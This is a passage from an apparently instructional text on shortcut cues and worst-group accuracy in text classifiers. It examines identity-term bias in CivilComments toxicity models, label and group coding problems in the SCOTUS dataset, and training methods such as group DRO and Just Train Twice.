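FPR is the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the model marks as toxic, and FPR_t is the same rate for sentences that contain the term t.

They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. They chose passages containing the most affected terms, so that these terms would be no more common in toxic text than in the data overall. The sum of departures fell by 29%. When they added the same number of random passages instead, it rose by 5%. The two additions differed mainly in the link between terms and labels, so the result is good evidence that the models had learned that link.

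Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) give an even simpler demonstration in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Toxicity classifiers marked "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. Only one word differs, so that word must account for the change. However, news comments are usually longer, so a single word may matter less in them.

### Metrics based on the order of scores

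A toxicity model gives each comment a score, and its user chooses the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Error rates depend on that threshold, so Borkan and co-workers built their metrics from AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

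Each identity has three AUCs, each calculated from a different set of comments. The "background" is every comment that does not mention the identity, and "positive" means toxic.

| Metric | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the identity | Mention the identity | The model confuses toxic and harmless comments about the identity |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Mention the identity | Harmless mentions get scores that are too high |
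| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention the identity | Background | Toxic mentions get scores that are too low |

A model can order the comments about one identity perfectly and still score all of them too high. In a simulation of this case, Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC stayed at 1.0 while BPSN AUC fell to 0.76. Borkan and colleagues found the same pattern in the first version of Perspective API when they ran it on template sentences:

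| Term | Subgroup AUC | BNSP AUC | BPSN AUC | BPSN AUC, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| straight | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The value of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" usually got a higher score than a toxic sentence without it. Yet among sentences with the word, the model almost always scored the toxic ones higher than the harmless ones. It could recognise abuse, but the word itself raised the score. Jigsaw built the later version by adding harmless examples. On real comments, most of the improvement was in those under 100 characters, where the developers had added the most examples.

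Models trained on CivilComments have the same weakness. Duchêne and co-workers compared 16 of them and found that BPSN AUC was generally lower than BNSP AUC. A version of RoBERTa that did especially well on these measures averaged 0.90 for BPSN AUC and 0.96 for BNSP AUC across identities. Scores were lowest for mentions of Black, homosexual, Muslim and white people.

A general bias against the answer "toxic" would not produce this gap, because lowering every score by the same amount changes neither the order of the comments nor the AUC. But the gap does not prove that the model relies on identity words either, because harmless comments in a heated debate may resemble toxic ones in other ways.

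### Sixteen overlapping groups or four separate ones

Group tests usually use the version of the dataset that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for testing models on realistic changes in the data. They kept the 448,000 comments with identity ratings and left out about 1.5 million that had only toxicity labels. They also divided the comments by news article, so that no article has comments in both the training and the test data.

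The evaluation covers eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. "LGBTQ" and "other religions" each combine several of the original categories to provide enough comments to measure accuracy. Each identity is mentioned in at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments.

Koh and co-workers replaced the competition's combination of AUCs with worst-group accuracy. They wanted a simpler measure and noted that Subgroup AUC can mislead because it assumes a classifier may use a different threshold for each identity. Dividing each identity by label gives 16 groups. Without this division, two identities could have the same accuracy even though the model flagged harmless comments about one and missed abuse of the other.

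These groups differ from the usual definition because a comment can belong to several of them or to none. One harmless comment reads, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" It belongs to the non-toxic Black group, which has 3,335 test comments, and to the non-toxic LGBTQ group, which has 3,210. If a model marks it as toxic, accuracy on each group falls by about 0.03 percentage points, while the mistake counts only once toward average accuracy.

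About 59% of the test comments mention none of the eight identities, so they belong to none of the 16 groups. A model could miss every toxic comment among them without lowering its worst-group accuracy.

Gee and colleagues use a simpler scheme, in which the attribute is whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. Every comment then belongs to exactly one of four groups, and the bicycle comment is in "non-toxic with an identity". But this group combines 46,185 test comments about very different people. If a model often flags harmless comments about Black people but does well on the much more numerous ones about women and Christians, the group's accuracy largely hides the problem.

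The training data divide as follows:

| Label | Without an identity | With an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 148,186 | 90,337 |
| Toxic | 12,731 | 17,784 |
| Share toxic | 7.9% | 16.4% |

Of the 108,121 comments that mention an identity, 17,784 (16%) are toxic, compared with 12,731 of the 160,917 other comments (8%). Comments that mention an identity are thus twice as likely to be toxic, but five out of six are still harmless.

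A model given only whether a comment mentions an identity would therefore be most accurate if it always answered "non-toxic". It would be right on 148,186 + 90,337 of the 269,038 training comments, or 89%. It would be wrong on every toxic comment, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero in both schemes. As in Mailbox B, class imbalance alone would cause this failure. An identity mention is a weaker cue than a listed negation word in MultiNLI, which is enough to favour "contradiction".

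### Ordinary training misses toxic comments

Koh and co-workers trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 92.2%, less than four points higher than always answering "non-toxic" would score. Its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, averaged over five runs. It was less accurate on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones overall, and it correctly classified only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions. In an earlier experiment with the standard BERT model, the group with the lowest accuracy was toxic comments that mention Christianity, at 58.0%.

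The group of toxic comments about other religions has only 520 test examples, so its accuracy is uncertain by about four points either way. The weakest group probably varied between runs, which would explain why the average of the lowest scores is below 57.4%.

With the four-group scheme, Gee and co-workers found that BERT had an accuracy of 93.0% on average and 52.2% on the worst group. That group must also be a toxic one. The two non-toxic groups make up 54% and 35% of the test set, so a model that got nearly half of either wrong could not average 93%.

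These errors leave abuse online for the site's users to see. At 57.4% accuracy, the model misses more than four in ten toxic comments that mention other religions. An error in a non-toxic group may lead a site that relies on the model to remove or hold back a harmless comment. The groups depend on what a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it, so a Black reader describing a personal experience and a white reader discussing civil rights could both lose a comment this way.

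Class imbalance explains the low scores under ordinary training better than reliance on identity words does. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by nearly eight to one, so ordinary training favours "non-toxic" in doubtful cases. The weakest groups are toxic comments that mention an identity. A model that treated such mentions as a sign of toxicity would catch more of these comments, and its extra errors would be on non-toxic ones. This pattern supports Marchenko and Somov's warning about worst-group accuracy on CivilComments.

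Mentions of Christianity may have a small effect of their own. In the test set, 9% of comments that mention it are toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so a mention is weak evidence for "non-toxic".

### Equal weight for both labels makes the cue visible

Koh and co-workers also trained BERT with equal total weight on toxic and non-toxic comments. Average accuracy fell to 89.9%, while worst-group accuracy rose to 68.2%. The model was now least accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people.

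The counts show why the failure can move from one label to the other. Of the 4,872 test comments that mention Black people, 1,537 are toxic, or 32%, so the mention alone still favours "non-toxic". Giving the two labels equal weight makes each toxic comment count about 7.8 times as much as a non-toxic one. The weighted share of toxic comments is then

$$\frac{7.8 \times 1{,}537}{7.8 \times 1{,}537 + 3{,}335} \approx 78\%$$

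and the mention alone favours "toxic". For comments that mention Christianity, the same calculation gives only 45%. The training data have similar proportions, so the imbalance between labels had been masking a cue that becomes strong once the labels have equal weight.

Koh and colleagues list the accuracies of all 16 groups for a DistilBERT model that they trained with group DRO to balance its losses on the two labels. The table below adds the share of toxic comments, calculated from the test counts:

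| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the model flags the non-toxic ones. Accuracy on non-toxic comments is 20 points lower for mentions of Black people than for mentions of Christians. On toxic comments, it is 10 points higher for mentions of Black people. Negation has a similar effect in MultiNLI. Class imbalance cannot explain these gaps, because each is between two groups with the same label.

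A model could produce such a pattern without paying any attention to identity, however. Imagine one that judges comments by tone alone and gives each a probability of either 10% or 60% of being toxic. Both probabilities are accurate, and the model answers "toxic" above 50%. It reads 1,000 comments on each of two topics, one calm and one heated:

| Topic | Comments at 10% | Comments at 60% | Non-toxic comments correct | Toxic comments correct |
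|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 900 | 100 | 810 of 850 (95%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Heated | 600 | 400 | 540 of 700 (77%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |

The model treats comments with the same tone identically, but it flags far more of the harmless ones on the heated topic because more of them are borderline. Koh and co-workers acknowledge this problem. Comments about some identities may be more difficult and ambiguous than comments about others, so equal accuracy need not mean equal treatment. One could test this by training a model only on comments about one identity and seeing how well it does, but fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, too few for this test.

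Template sentences avoid the problem because their tone is the same for every identity. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT model on 25,500 CivilComments examples with new ratings and tested it on such templates. Its BPSN AUC was lower for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", meaning it scored harmless sentences with these words too high. Together with the table, this makes it likely that models trained on CivilComments rely on identity words to some extent, but it is unknown how much of the 20-point gap comes from that reliance.

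### Who decides what is toxic

Goyal and colleagues built that model as part of a study of the raters. They recruited three pools in the United States: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. A third of the 25,500 comments came from a search for mentions of African Americans, a third came from a search for mentions of LGBTQ people, and a third were neutral. Each comment received ratings from five people in each pool.

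On average, the pools differed little. The odds that a control rater would choose a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of an LGBTQ rater, and the difference between control and African American raters was not statistically significant. The pools disagreed more about particular comments. Each specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one step on a four-step scale for about 12% of comments. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of comments with identical averages.

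Some of this disagreement is chance, since two panels of five people from the same pool would also differ on some comments. The differences went in both directions about equally often, which is consistent with chance. Chance alone would not explain why the disputed comments mentioned identity so much more often, but comments that mention identity may be harder for everyone to judge.

For some comments, the choice of raters reverses the label. One comment read, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four out of five control raters found it toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal human behaviour. None of the control raters found it toxic, but all five LGBTQ raters did. A model that labels both comments "non-toxic" gets one of them right under either group's labels, but which one depends on the group.

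Like the wrong labels in MultiNLI, disputed labels limit the score a good model can reach, especially in small groups, and so can lower worst-group accuracy. Among comments that mention Christianity, non-toxic ones outnumber toxic ones by nearly ten to one. If unusually strict panels called 2% of the harmless ones toxic, those comments would make up nearly a fifth of the group labelled toxic.

Disputed labels can also hide reliance on a cue. If raters tend to call a comment toxic because it contains the word "gay", a model that does the same will match their labels. The control pool's majority vote would label the comment about fear for gay family members "toxic", so a model that relied only on the word would count as correct. Worst-group accuracy would then understate the model's reliance on the word.

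Even a comparison between models can depend on the raters. Goyal and colleagues trained one BERT model on each pool's ratings. On the original CivilComments labels, the model trained on LGBTQ ratings had the lowest AUC, 0.869, compared with 0.903 for the control model and 0.914 for the one trained on African American ratings. On HateCheck, a separate test set for hate speech, it had the highest of the three, 0.792, compared with 0.746 and 0.709. It also scored a comment supporting gay marriage at 0.115, while the control model scored the same comment at 0.520, just above the usual threshold for "toxic".

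## SCOTUS: Supreme Court opinions grouped by the direction of the decision

SCOTUS contains 9,262 US Supreme Court opinions, which explain the Court's decisions. A classifier reads an opinion and chooses its issue area, such as criminal procedure or civil rights. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) published the collection in *FairLex*, along with datasets from Switzerland, China and the European Court of Human Rights, to test whether legal text classifiers work equally well for different groups of cases.

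The Supreme Court opinions are grouped by the direction of the decision (liberal or conservative) and by the type of respondent, the party that answers the appeal. For example, a search tool that found conservative privacy decisions more reliably than liberal ones might mislead a lawyer.

*Dataset Card for "FairLex"* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, lists 7,417 opinions from 1946–1982 for training, 914 from 1982–1991 for development and 931 from 1991–2016 for testing.

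### Labels from an expert's database

At least ten people judged each comment in CivilComments, whereas the issue areas in SCOTUS come from the Supreme Court Database, largely the work of one political scientist, Harold Spaeth. He started it in the 1980s with cases from 1953 onwards and later extended it back to 1946 and eventually to 1791. Spaeth says in the *Online Codebook* that he usually coded a modern case within a few days of the decision. He warns that errors, "actual or debatable", are always possible and invites users to redefine the categories.

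Coders for the Supreme Court Database first assign each case one of about 260 issues, such as school desegregation or plea bargaining, based on the Court's own statements about the subject of the dispute. A case about sex discrimination therefore gets that issue even if the Court decided it under the Constitution's general guarantee of equal protection. Each issue belongs to one of 14 issue areas, and the classifier has to predict the issue area.

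Some boundaries between the areas are set by convention. Cases about the due process rights of prisoners belong to due process, not criminal procedure. Criminal prosecutions under the tax laws belong to criminal procedure, while civil tax disputes belong to federal taxation. The documentation also suggests that users may want to treat privacy as part of civil rights, move the area for attorneys' fees and licences into economic activity, or count some judicial power cases as federalism.

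A classifier that files a privacy case under civil rights is thus wrong by the official label, although the database's documentation would allow that choice. Rice (2022) argues more generally in *Measuring the Issue Content of Supreme Court Opinions* that simple either-or indicators of what an opinion is about often leave out important information.

### What makes a decision liberal

The meaning of "liberal" depends on the issue. These are the main rules in the Supreme Court Database's *Decision Direction*:

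| Issue area | A liberal decision usually favours |
|---|---|
| Criminal procedure | The person accused or convicted of a crime |
| Civil rights, First Amendment, privacy | The person claiming the right |
| Due process | The person challenging the government, except in most disputes over property it has taken |
| Unions | The union, except in antitrust cases |
| Economic activity | The government, consumers or injured people against business |
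| Judicial power | The courts' use of their own power |
| Federalism | The federal government against a state |
| Federal taxation | The United States against the taxpayer |

If the government wins both a criminal prosecution and a civil claim over the same unpaid tax, the first decision counts as conservative and the second as liberal.

In SCOTUS, the direction of a decision depends partly on the label, because a person coding the direction must first identify the issue in the case. No single word in the opinion marks the direction, and the winner's name alone is not enough to assign it. In MultiNLI, by contrast, a program can find "never" in a hypothesis without knowing the label.

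Respondent type is less dependent on the label, but its categories are rough. The database has 311 different values for the respondent, which Chalkidis and colleagues sorted by hand into person, public entity, organisation, facility and other. The full mapping, in a script on Hugging Face, puts "railroad" under facility, together with shopping centres and nuclear power plants, but the National Railroad Passenger Corporation (Amtrak) under organisation. "Car dealer" and "American Medical Association" both count as persons. So does "child", but "juvenile" is under other. Because the types are so mixed, a difference between two of them is hard to interpret.

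### One coding choice can change both label and direction

Good Authority, a political science blog, uses *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969) to explain a weakness in how the direction of decisions is coded. The case concerned an agreement between two newspapers to run parts of their business jointly. A ruling for the newspapers is coded as liberal if the issue is freedom of the press, but as conservative if the issue is antitrust law, because it favours business over competition.

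The database's documentation has a similar example. In 1974 the Court allowed a health inspector to enter a company's land and check for smoke pollution without a warrant. The decision is conservative if the issue is search and seizure, but liberal if it is natural resources. The database can record both issues, but each opinion in SCOTUS has only one label.

Changing a doubtful label in MultiNLI or CivilComments moves an example to another group with the same attribute value. In these two Supreme Court cases, choosing a different issue would change both the label and the attribute. For instance, the Court ruled against the newspapers, so their case would move from the liberal economic activity group to the conservative First Amendment group.

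The coder's expectations could influence such choices. Someone who expects a liberal Court to reach liberal decisions may unintentionally choose the issue under which a decision counts as liberal. Harvey and Woodruff (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, tested this on a sample of broadly comparable cases. They found that the issue codes depended on who had won and on the Court's known preferences at the time, as confirmation bias predicts. Spaeth knew both because he coded cases soon after they were decided.

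This bias could create a link between issue area and direction that comes from the coding and not from the Court's decisions. But it can only affect cases with more than one plausible issue, so it would not affect a murder appeal, which coders will classify as criminal procedure whatever they expect.

### Sorting out the names of the groups

Gee and colleagues crossed 11 issue areas with two decision directions, which gives 22 groups. Sources contradict each other on several points about the data, and one has to resolve these before using the paper's group sizes.

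Chalkidis and colleagues refer to 14 issue areas, but *Fairlex*, the Hugging Face script that loads the data, lists 11. It omits interstate relations, private action and miscellaneous. The first two could hardly have appeared in the groups anyway, because the database never gives decisions about interstate relations a liberal or conservative direction, and private action applies only to cases from before 1946.

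The last label in the script is "Federal Taxation", while Gee and colleagues call it "Interstate Relations". The script must be right, because all 276 training cases with this label have a direction. The other name probably comes from the Supreme Court Database's full list of 14 areas, where interstate relations is number 11 and federal taxation is number 12.

The directions also seem to be the wrong way round in one source. The script lists conservative first, which makes it code 0, but Gee and colleagues give code 0 as liberal. Two checks favour the script:

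- According to Chalkidis and colleagues, 51.5% of the training cases with a known group are liberal. In Gee and colleagues' counts, code 1 makes up 51.5% of the training cases and code 0 makes up 48.5%.
- The dataset card shows a sample case, *Michigan National Bank v. Michigan* (1961), with the label federalism and direction 0. The Court upheld the state's tax on bank shares, and a win for a state in a federalism case is normally conservative.

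With the names corrected in this way, the groups have the following sizes:

| Issue area | Training: conservative | Training: liberal | Test: conservative | Test: liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal procedure | 869 | 701 | 114 | 101 |
| Civil rights | 536 | 683 | 72 | 90 |
| First Amendment | 267 | 334 | 37 | 39 |
| Due process | 130 | 162 | 23 | 24 |
| Privacy | 66 | 29 | 6 | 3 |
| Attorneys | 34 | 32 | 4 | 6 |
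| Unions | 149 | 174 | 20 | 28 |
| Economic activity | 644 | 925 | 70 | 112 |
| Judicial power | 689 | 384 | 75 | 39 |
| Federalism | 144 | 189 | 13 | 22 |
| Federal taxation | 67 | 209 | 4 | 29 |

The training counts add up to the expected 7,417. Chalkidis and colleagues report group sizes that add up to only 6,481, and they do not explain the difference.

The dates need checking as well. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) describes another version of the dataset, with the same three periods and all 14 issue areas. It has about 5,000 opinions for training, 1,400 for development and 1,400 for testing. The FairLex version is larger overall but has a third fewer opinions for 1991–2016. The three issue areas it omits are probably too rare to explain this, so the dates of at least one version are doubtful. Anyone measuring a classifier's performance on later cases should look up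 when the Court decided them. Scores from the two versions are also not comparable, even though both are called SCOTUS.

### Direction is a weak and barely visible cue

The group sizes show how much the direction of a decision could improve a model's accuracy. Without any information about an opinion, the best guess is criminal procedure, which is right for 21.2% of the training cases. A model given only the direction would do best to answer "criminal procedure" for conservative decisions and "economic activity" for liberal ones. It would be right on 869 + 925 of the 7,417 cases, or 24.2%, a gain of three percentage points.

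The direction of a decision is more strongly linked to some issue areas than to others. About 76% of the federal taxation decisions are liberal, compared with 52% of all decisions, and 64% of the judicial power decisions are conservative. But a model can use this link only if it can infer the direction from the text.

Fang, Cohn and colleagues (2023), in *Super-SCOTUS*, tried to predict the direction with BERT. Their input was the syllabus, a summary of the case by the Court's reporter. BERT can read only about 500 tokens at a time, which are words or pieces of words, so they used either the beginning or the end of each syllabus. They tested the models on 536 cases from 2011–2019:

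| Method | Accuracy in predicting direction |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common direction | 52.1% |
| BERT, beginning of the syllabus | 53.7% |
| BERT, end of the syllabus | 66.2% |

With 536 cases, these accuracies have a margin of error of about four points, so the beginning of the syllabus gave no measurable advantage. The end usually includes whether the Court affirmed or reversed the lower court's judgment. Even this information was of limited use, since the direction of a decision also depends on who won and what the issue was. Performance varied by area of law, with a macro-F1 (which gives both directions equal weight) of 77.4 for civil rights but only 54.5 for economic activity.

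Gee and colleagues gave BERT only the first 512 tokens of each opinion. The sample on the dataset card begins with the name and date of the case, followed by what looks like the start of a summary. If most texts begin this way, those tokens are roughly the part from which Fang and colleagues could not predict the direction of the decision, so BERT is unlikely to have used direction as a shortcut to the issue area.

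The model's accuracy could still differ between liberal and conservative decisions, because those in the same area may concern different issues, some of which are harder to recognise. Such a difference would not show that the model used the direction itself.

### Two scores for ordinary training

Chalkidis and colleagues and Gee and colleagues both used ordinary training on SCOTUS, and their results seem to tell opposite stories:

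| | Chalkidis and colleagues | Gee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2 directions | 22 pairs of issue area and direction |
| Measure | Macro-F1 over issue areas | Accuracy |
| Text read by the model | Up to 4,096 tokens | First 512 tokens |
| Higher figure | 80.8 (conservative) | 82.6% (average) |
| Lower figure | 76.2 (liberal) | 50.4% (worst group) |

The 4.6-point gap between decision directions suggests that the classifier works almost equally well for both, but the 32-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy suggests a serious failure.

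Much of the contrast comes from how the decisions are grouped. Chalkidis and colleagues put all liberal decisions into one group and all conservative decisions into another, which departs from the usual definition of a group. Good results on liberal criminal cases can then hide poor results on liberal privacy cases.

Macro-F1 limits this effect, because it gives every issue area equal weight. The F1 score for one area is

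$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of cases the model correctly assigns to the area, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the mean of these scores over all areas.

Weighting every area equally also makes the score sensitive to a few cases. The test set has only three liberal privacy decisions. If a model finds one, misses the other two and assigns no other liberal case to privacy, its F1 for that area is 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5. This lowers macro-F1 for liberal decisions by 0.5 / 11, or about 4.5 points, compared with finding all three. Two errors could therefore produce nearly the whole gap between the directions. Chalkidis and colleagues averaged their scores over five training runs, but every run used the same three test cases.

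Liberal decisions have the lower score even though they are slightly more common in training, and a search of the data found no simple explanation. The mix of issue areas changes about equally between training and test data for both directions. Among respondent types, facilities have by far the fewest training cases, 140, yet their macro-F1 of 80.7 is higher than the 74.9 for persons, who have 1,847.

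Chalkidis and colleagues also calculated the share of each direction's test cases that belongs to the issue area with the worst results. It is 17% for conservative decisions and 8% for liberal ones. They count this as a case in which a larger share goes with more error, but conservative decisions have both the larger share and the better score.

Judicial power is the only one of the 11 areas that matches these two percentages, with 17% of the conservative test cases (75 of 438) and 8% of the liberal ones (39 of 493). No area matches if the two direction names are swapped. The match supports the corrected names and suggests that judicial power was the hardest area for the model, even though it has more than a thousand training cases. This is probably because judicial power cases can arise from any kind of dispute. For example, an opinion about whether a federal court may hear a strike case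 will contain many words typical of union cases.

Word choice alone is enough to classify most opinions. Chalkidis and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on the frequencies of words and short phrases, and its macro-F1 averaged 77.5 over the two directions, compared with 78.1 for their language model. Training methods designed to help groups that a model classifies poorly did not consistently improve on ordinary training.

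### When a group has three test cases

The five smallest test groups contain 3, 4, 4, 6 and 6 opinions. In the group of three, one wrong answer lowers accuracy from 100% to 67%, and a second lowers it to 33%. Because worst-group accuracy is the lowest of 22 scores, it tends to reflect chance errors in one of the small groups.

To see how large this effect is, imagine a classifier with no weak group at all. Its true accuracy is 82.6% in every group, equal to the average that Gee and colleagues report, and its errors are independent. The probability that it gets at most half of n test cases right is

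$$P_n = \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.826^{k}\, 0.174^{\,n-k}$$

| Cases in the group | Correct answers for a score of 50% or less | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 14.2% |
| 6 | 0 to 3 | 6.9% |

The probability that at least one of the five groups scores 50% or less is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.080)\,(1 - 0.142)^2\,(1 - 0.069)^2 \approx 0.41$$

A classifier that was equally accurate on every group would have a worst-group accuracy of 50% or less in about four out of ten test sets of this kind. On its own, a score near 50% is therefore weak evidence that a particular group is difficult.

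Gee and colleagues' 50.4% is an average over five training runs, which makes it more stable than a single result. But all five runs use the same test cases, so if the three liberal privacy opinions are unusual, averaging does not correct for that.

But the small groups cannot be the whole explanation. The five smallest have 3, 4 or 6 cases each, so accuracy on any of them is a multiple of one twelfth. If one of them had been the worst group in every run, the average over five runs could have been 50.0% or 51.7%, but nothing in between. The published figure is 50.36%, so in at least one run the lowest accuracy came from a larger group. The next smallest group has 13 cases, and the imagined classifier would have only a 0.3% chance of scoring 50% or less on it. Either the worst score in that run was well above 50%, or the model has a real weakness in one of the larger groups.

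Gee and colleagues publish only the average and the lowest accuracy for SCOTUS, so readers can't tell which group was the worst. Privacy and attorneys are obvious candidates because they have 95 and 66 training cases, compared with 1,570 for criminal procedure. A failure on them would probably result from class imbalance, as in Mailbox B. Judicial power is another candidate because Chalkidis and colleagues' model seems to have done poorly on it.

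Comparing the two directions within the same area would be a better test of whether direction matters, because it holds the label fixed, but the data allow only a rough comparison. Criminal procedure has the largest pair of groups, with 114 conservative and 101 liberal test cases, and a difference between them would still be uncertain by about ten points either way. Every SCOTUS group has fewer than 125 test cases, while each of the 16 CivilComments groups has at least 500 test examples.

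## Training methods that raise the worst group's score

In ordinary training, a group of 1,521 examples among 206,175 has little influence on the model. Researchers have proposed several ways to give such groups more influence. Each method suits a particular kind of failure, so testing which ones help on a dataset is also a way to learn why the model failed. If a model improves when both labels get equal weight, for example, class imbalance was probably part of the problem.

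### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Because the loss is averaged within each group, the 1,521 entailments with negation in MultiNLI can determine the result as well as the 67,376 without it. Training requires the group of every example, but the finished model takes only the text as input.

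It is hard to train on the maximum directly. The worst group can change from one step to the next, and Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group afresh each time, was sometimes unstable. They therefore gave each group a weight q_g, with all weights adding up to 1, and rewrote the problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

The sum is largest when the worst group has all the weight, so both versions have the same solution. In the new version, however, the weights can move gradually. Each training step multiplies every weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

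$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The step size η controls how fast the group weights change, and its default is 0.01. After updating these weights, the same training step adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss. The procedure adds less than 5% to the training time. Sagawa and colleagues proved that it approaches the best solution when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped). The proof does not apply to neural networks such as BERT, whose loss is not convex.

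Suppose a model half-trained on the invented Mailbox A has the losses below, and all four groups start with equal weight. A loss of 2.00 means the model typically gives the correct label a probability of about 14%.

| Group | Share of data | Loss | Starting weight | After 1 update | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint with "!" | 40% | 0.05 | 25% | 24.8% | 9.4% |
| Complaint without "!" | 10% | 0.30 | 25% | 24.9% | 12.1% |
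| Other with "!" | 4% | 2.00 | 25% | 25.3% | 66.3% |
| Other without "!" | 46% | 0.30 | 25% | 24.9% | 12.1% |

For the cheerful thank-you notes in the third row, the update multiplies their weight of 0.25 by e^(0.01 × 2.00), which gives 0.2551. The four products add up to 1.0067, so the new weight is 0.2551 / 1.0067, or 25.3%. If the losses stayed the same, a hundred updates would raise it to two thirds, compared with 4% in ordinary training. In practice, their loss falls as the model learns to classify them, and their weight then grows more slowly or shrinks.

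### Why group DRO has to stop early on MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with both methods, once for 20 passes through the data and once for only three:

| Passes | Method | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ordinary training | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| 20 | Group DRO | 82.0% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| 3 | Ordinary training | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
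| 3 | Group DRO | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

After 20 passes through the training data, group DRO gains almost nothing. A model that classifies nearly every training example correctly has a loss near zero in every group, so it is close to optimal for both methods, and changing the group weights has little effect. With three passes, the model still makes training errors, and group DRO raises worst-group test accuracy by nearly 12 points while lowering average accuracy by 1.4 points.

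Early stopping and penalties on large parameters are both forms of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A strong penalty worked well on the Waterbirds images, where worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with group DRO and 21.3% with ordinary training. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths, and none worked better than no penalty.

One explanation for the benefit of regularisation is that it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so that better training accuracy on the worst group carries over to the test. This accounts for only part of the gain on MultiNLI. After three passes, worst-group accuracy was higher with group DRO than with ordinary training, by 4.7 points on the training data and 11.7 points on the test data. It fell from training to test by 12.6 points with ordinary training and 5.6 points with group DRO,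 although the worst group may not have been the same in both sets. Group DRO therefore seems to have helped the model learn rules that also work on new examples from these groups, as well as fit more of the training examples.

Sagawa and colleagues also propose a correction for small groups, which are especially prone to overfitting. They add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 Waterbirds images of water birds on land, but only 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 images of land birds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

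A simpler alternative is to give all groups equal weight throughout training. On MultiNLI, this did worse than ordinary training, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% compared with 66.4%, even though Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods for the worst group. Group DRO, tuned the same way, reached 77.7%. With equal weights, training samples each entailment with negation about 44 times as often as each entailment without it, whether or not the model still misclassifies them. Group DRO increases a group's relative weight only while its loss is higher than the other groups'.

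Better fixed weights might not solve the problem. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. But Sagawa and colleagues constructed a non-convex example with two data points in which every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0, while the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6.

### Just Train Twice

A program can label the groups in MultiNLI, but people had to mark the identities in CivilComments. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method that needs no group labels for the training data:

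1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Train a new model on all the data, with each example in the error set repeated several times.

Ideally, a briefly trained model relies on the misleading cue, so its errors are the examples where the cue fails. The best settings on both text datasets were two passes over the training data for the first model and six copies of each example it misclassified.

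Liu and colleagues compared the method with group DRO and with two others that do not use group labels in training. CVaR DRO trains on the examples with the highest losses, which it reselects at every step. Learning from Failure trains two models side by side and gives more weight in the second model's training to examples that are hard for the first. The CivilComments scores are for the 16 overlapping groups.

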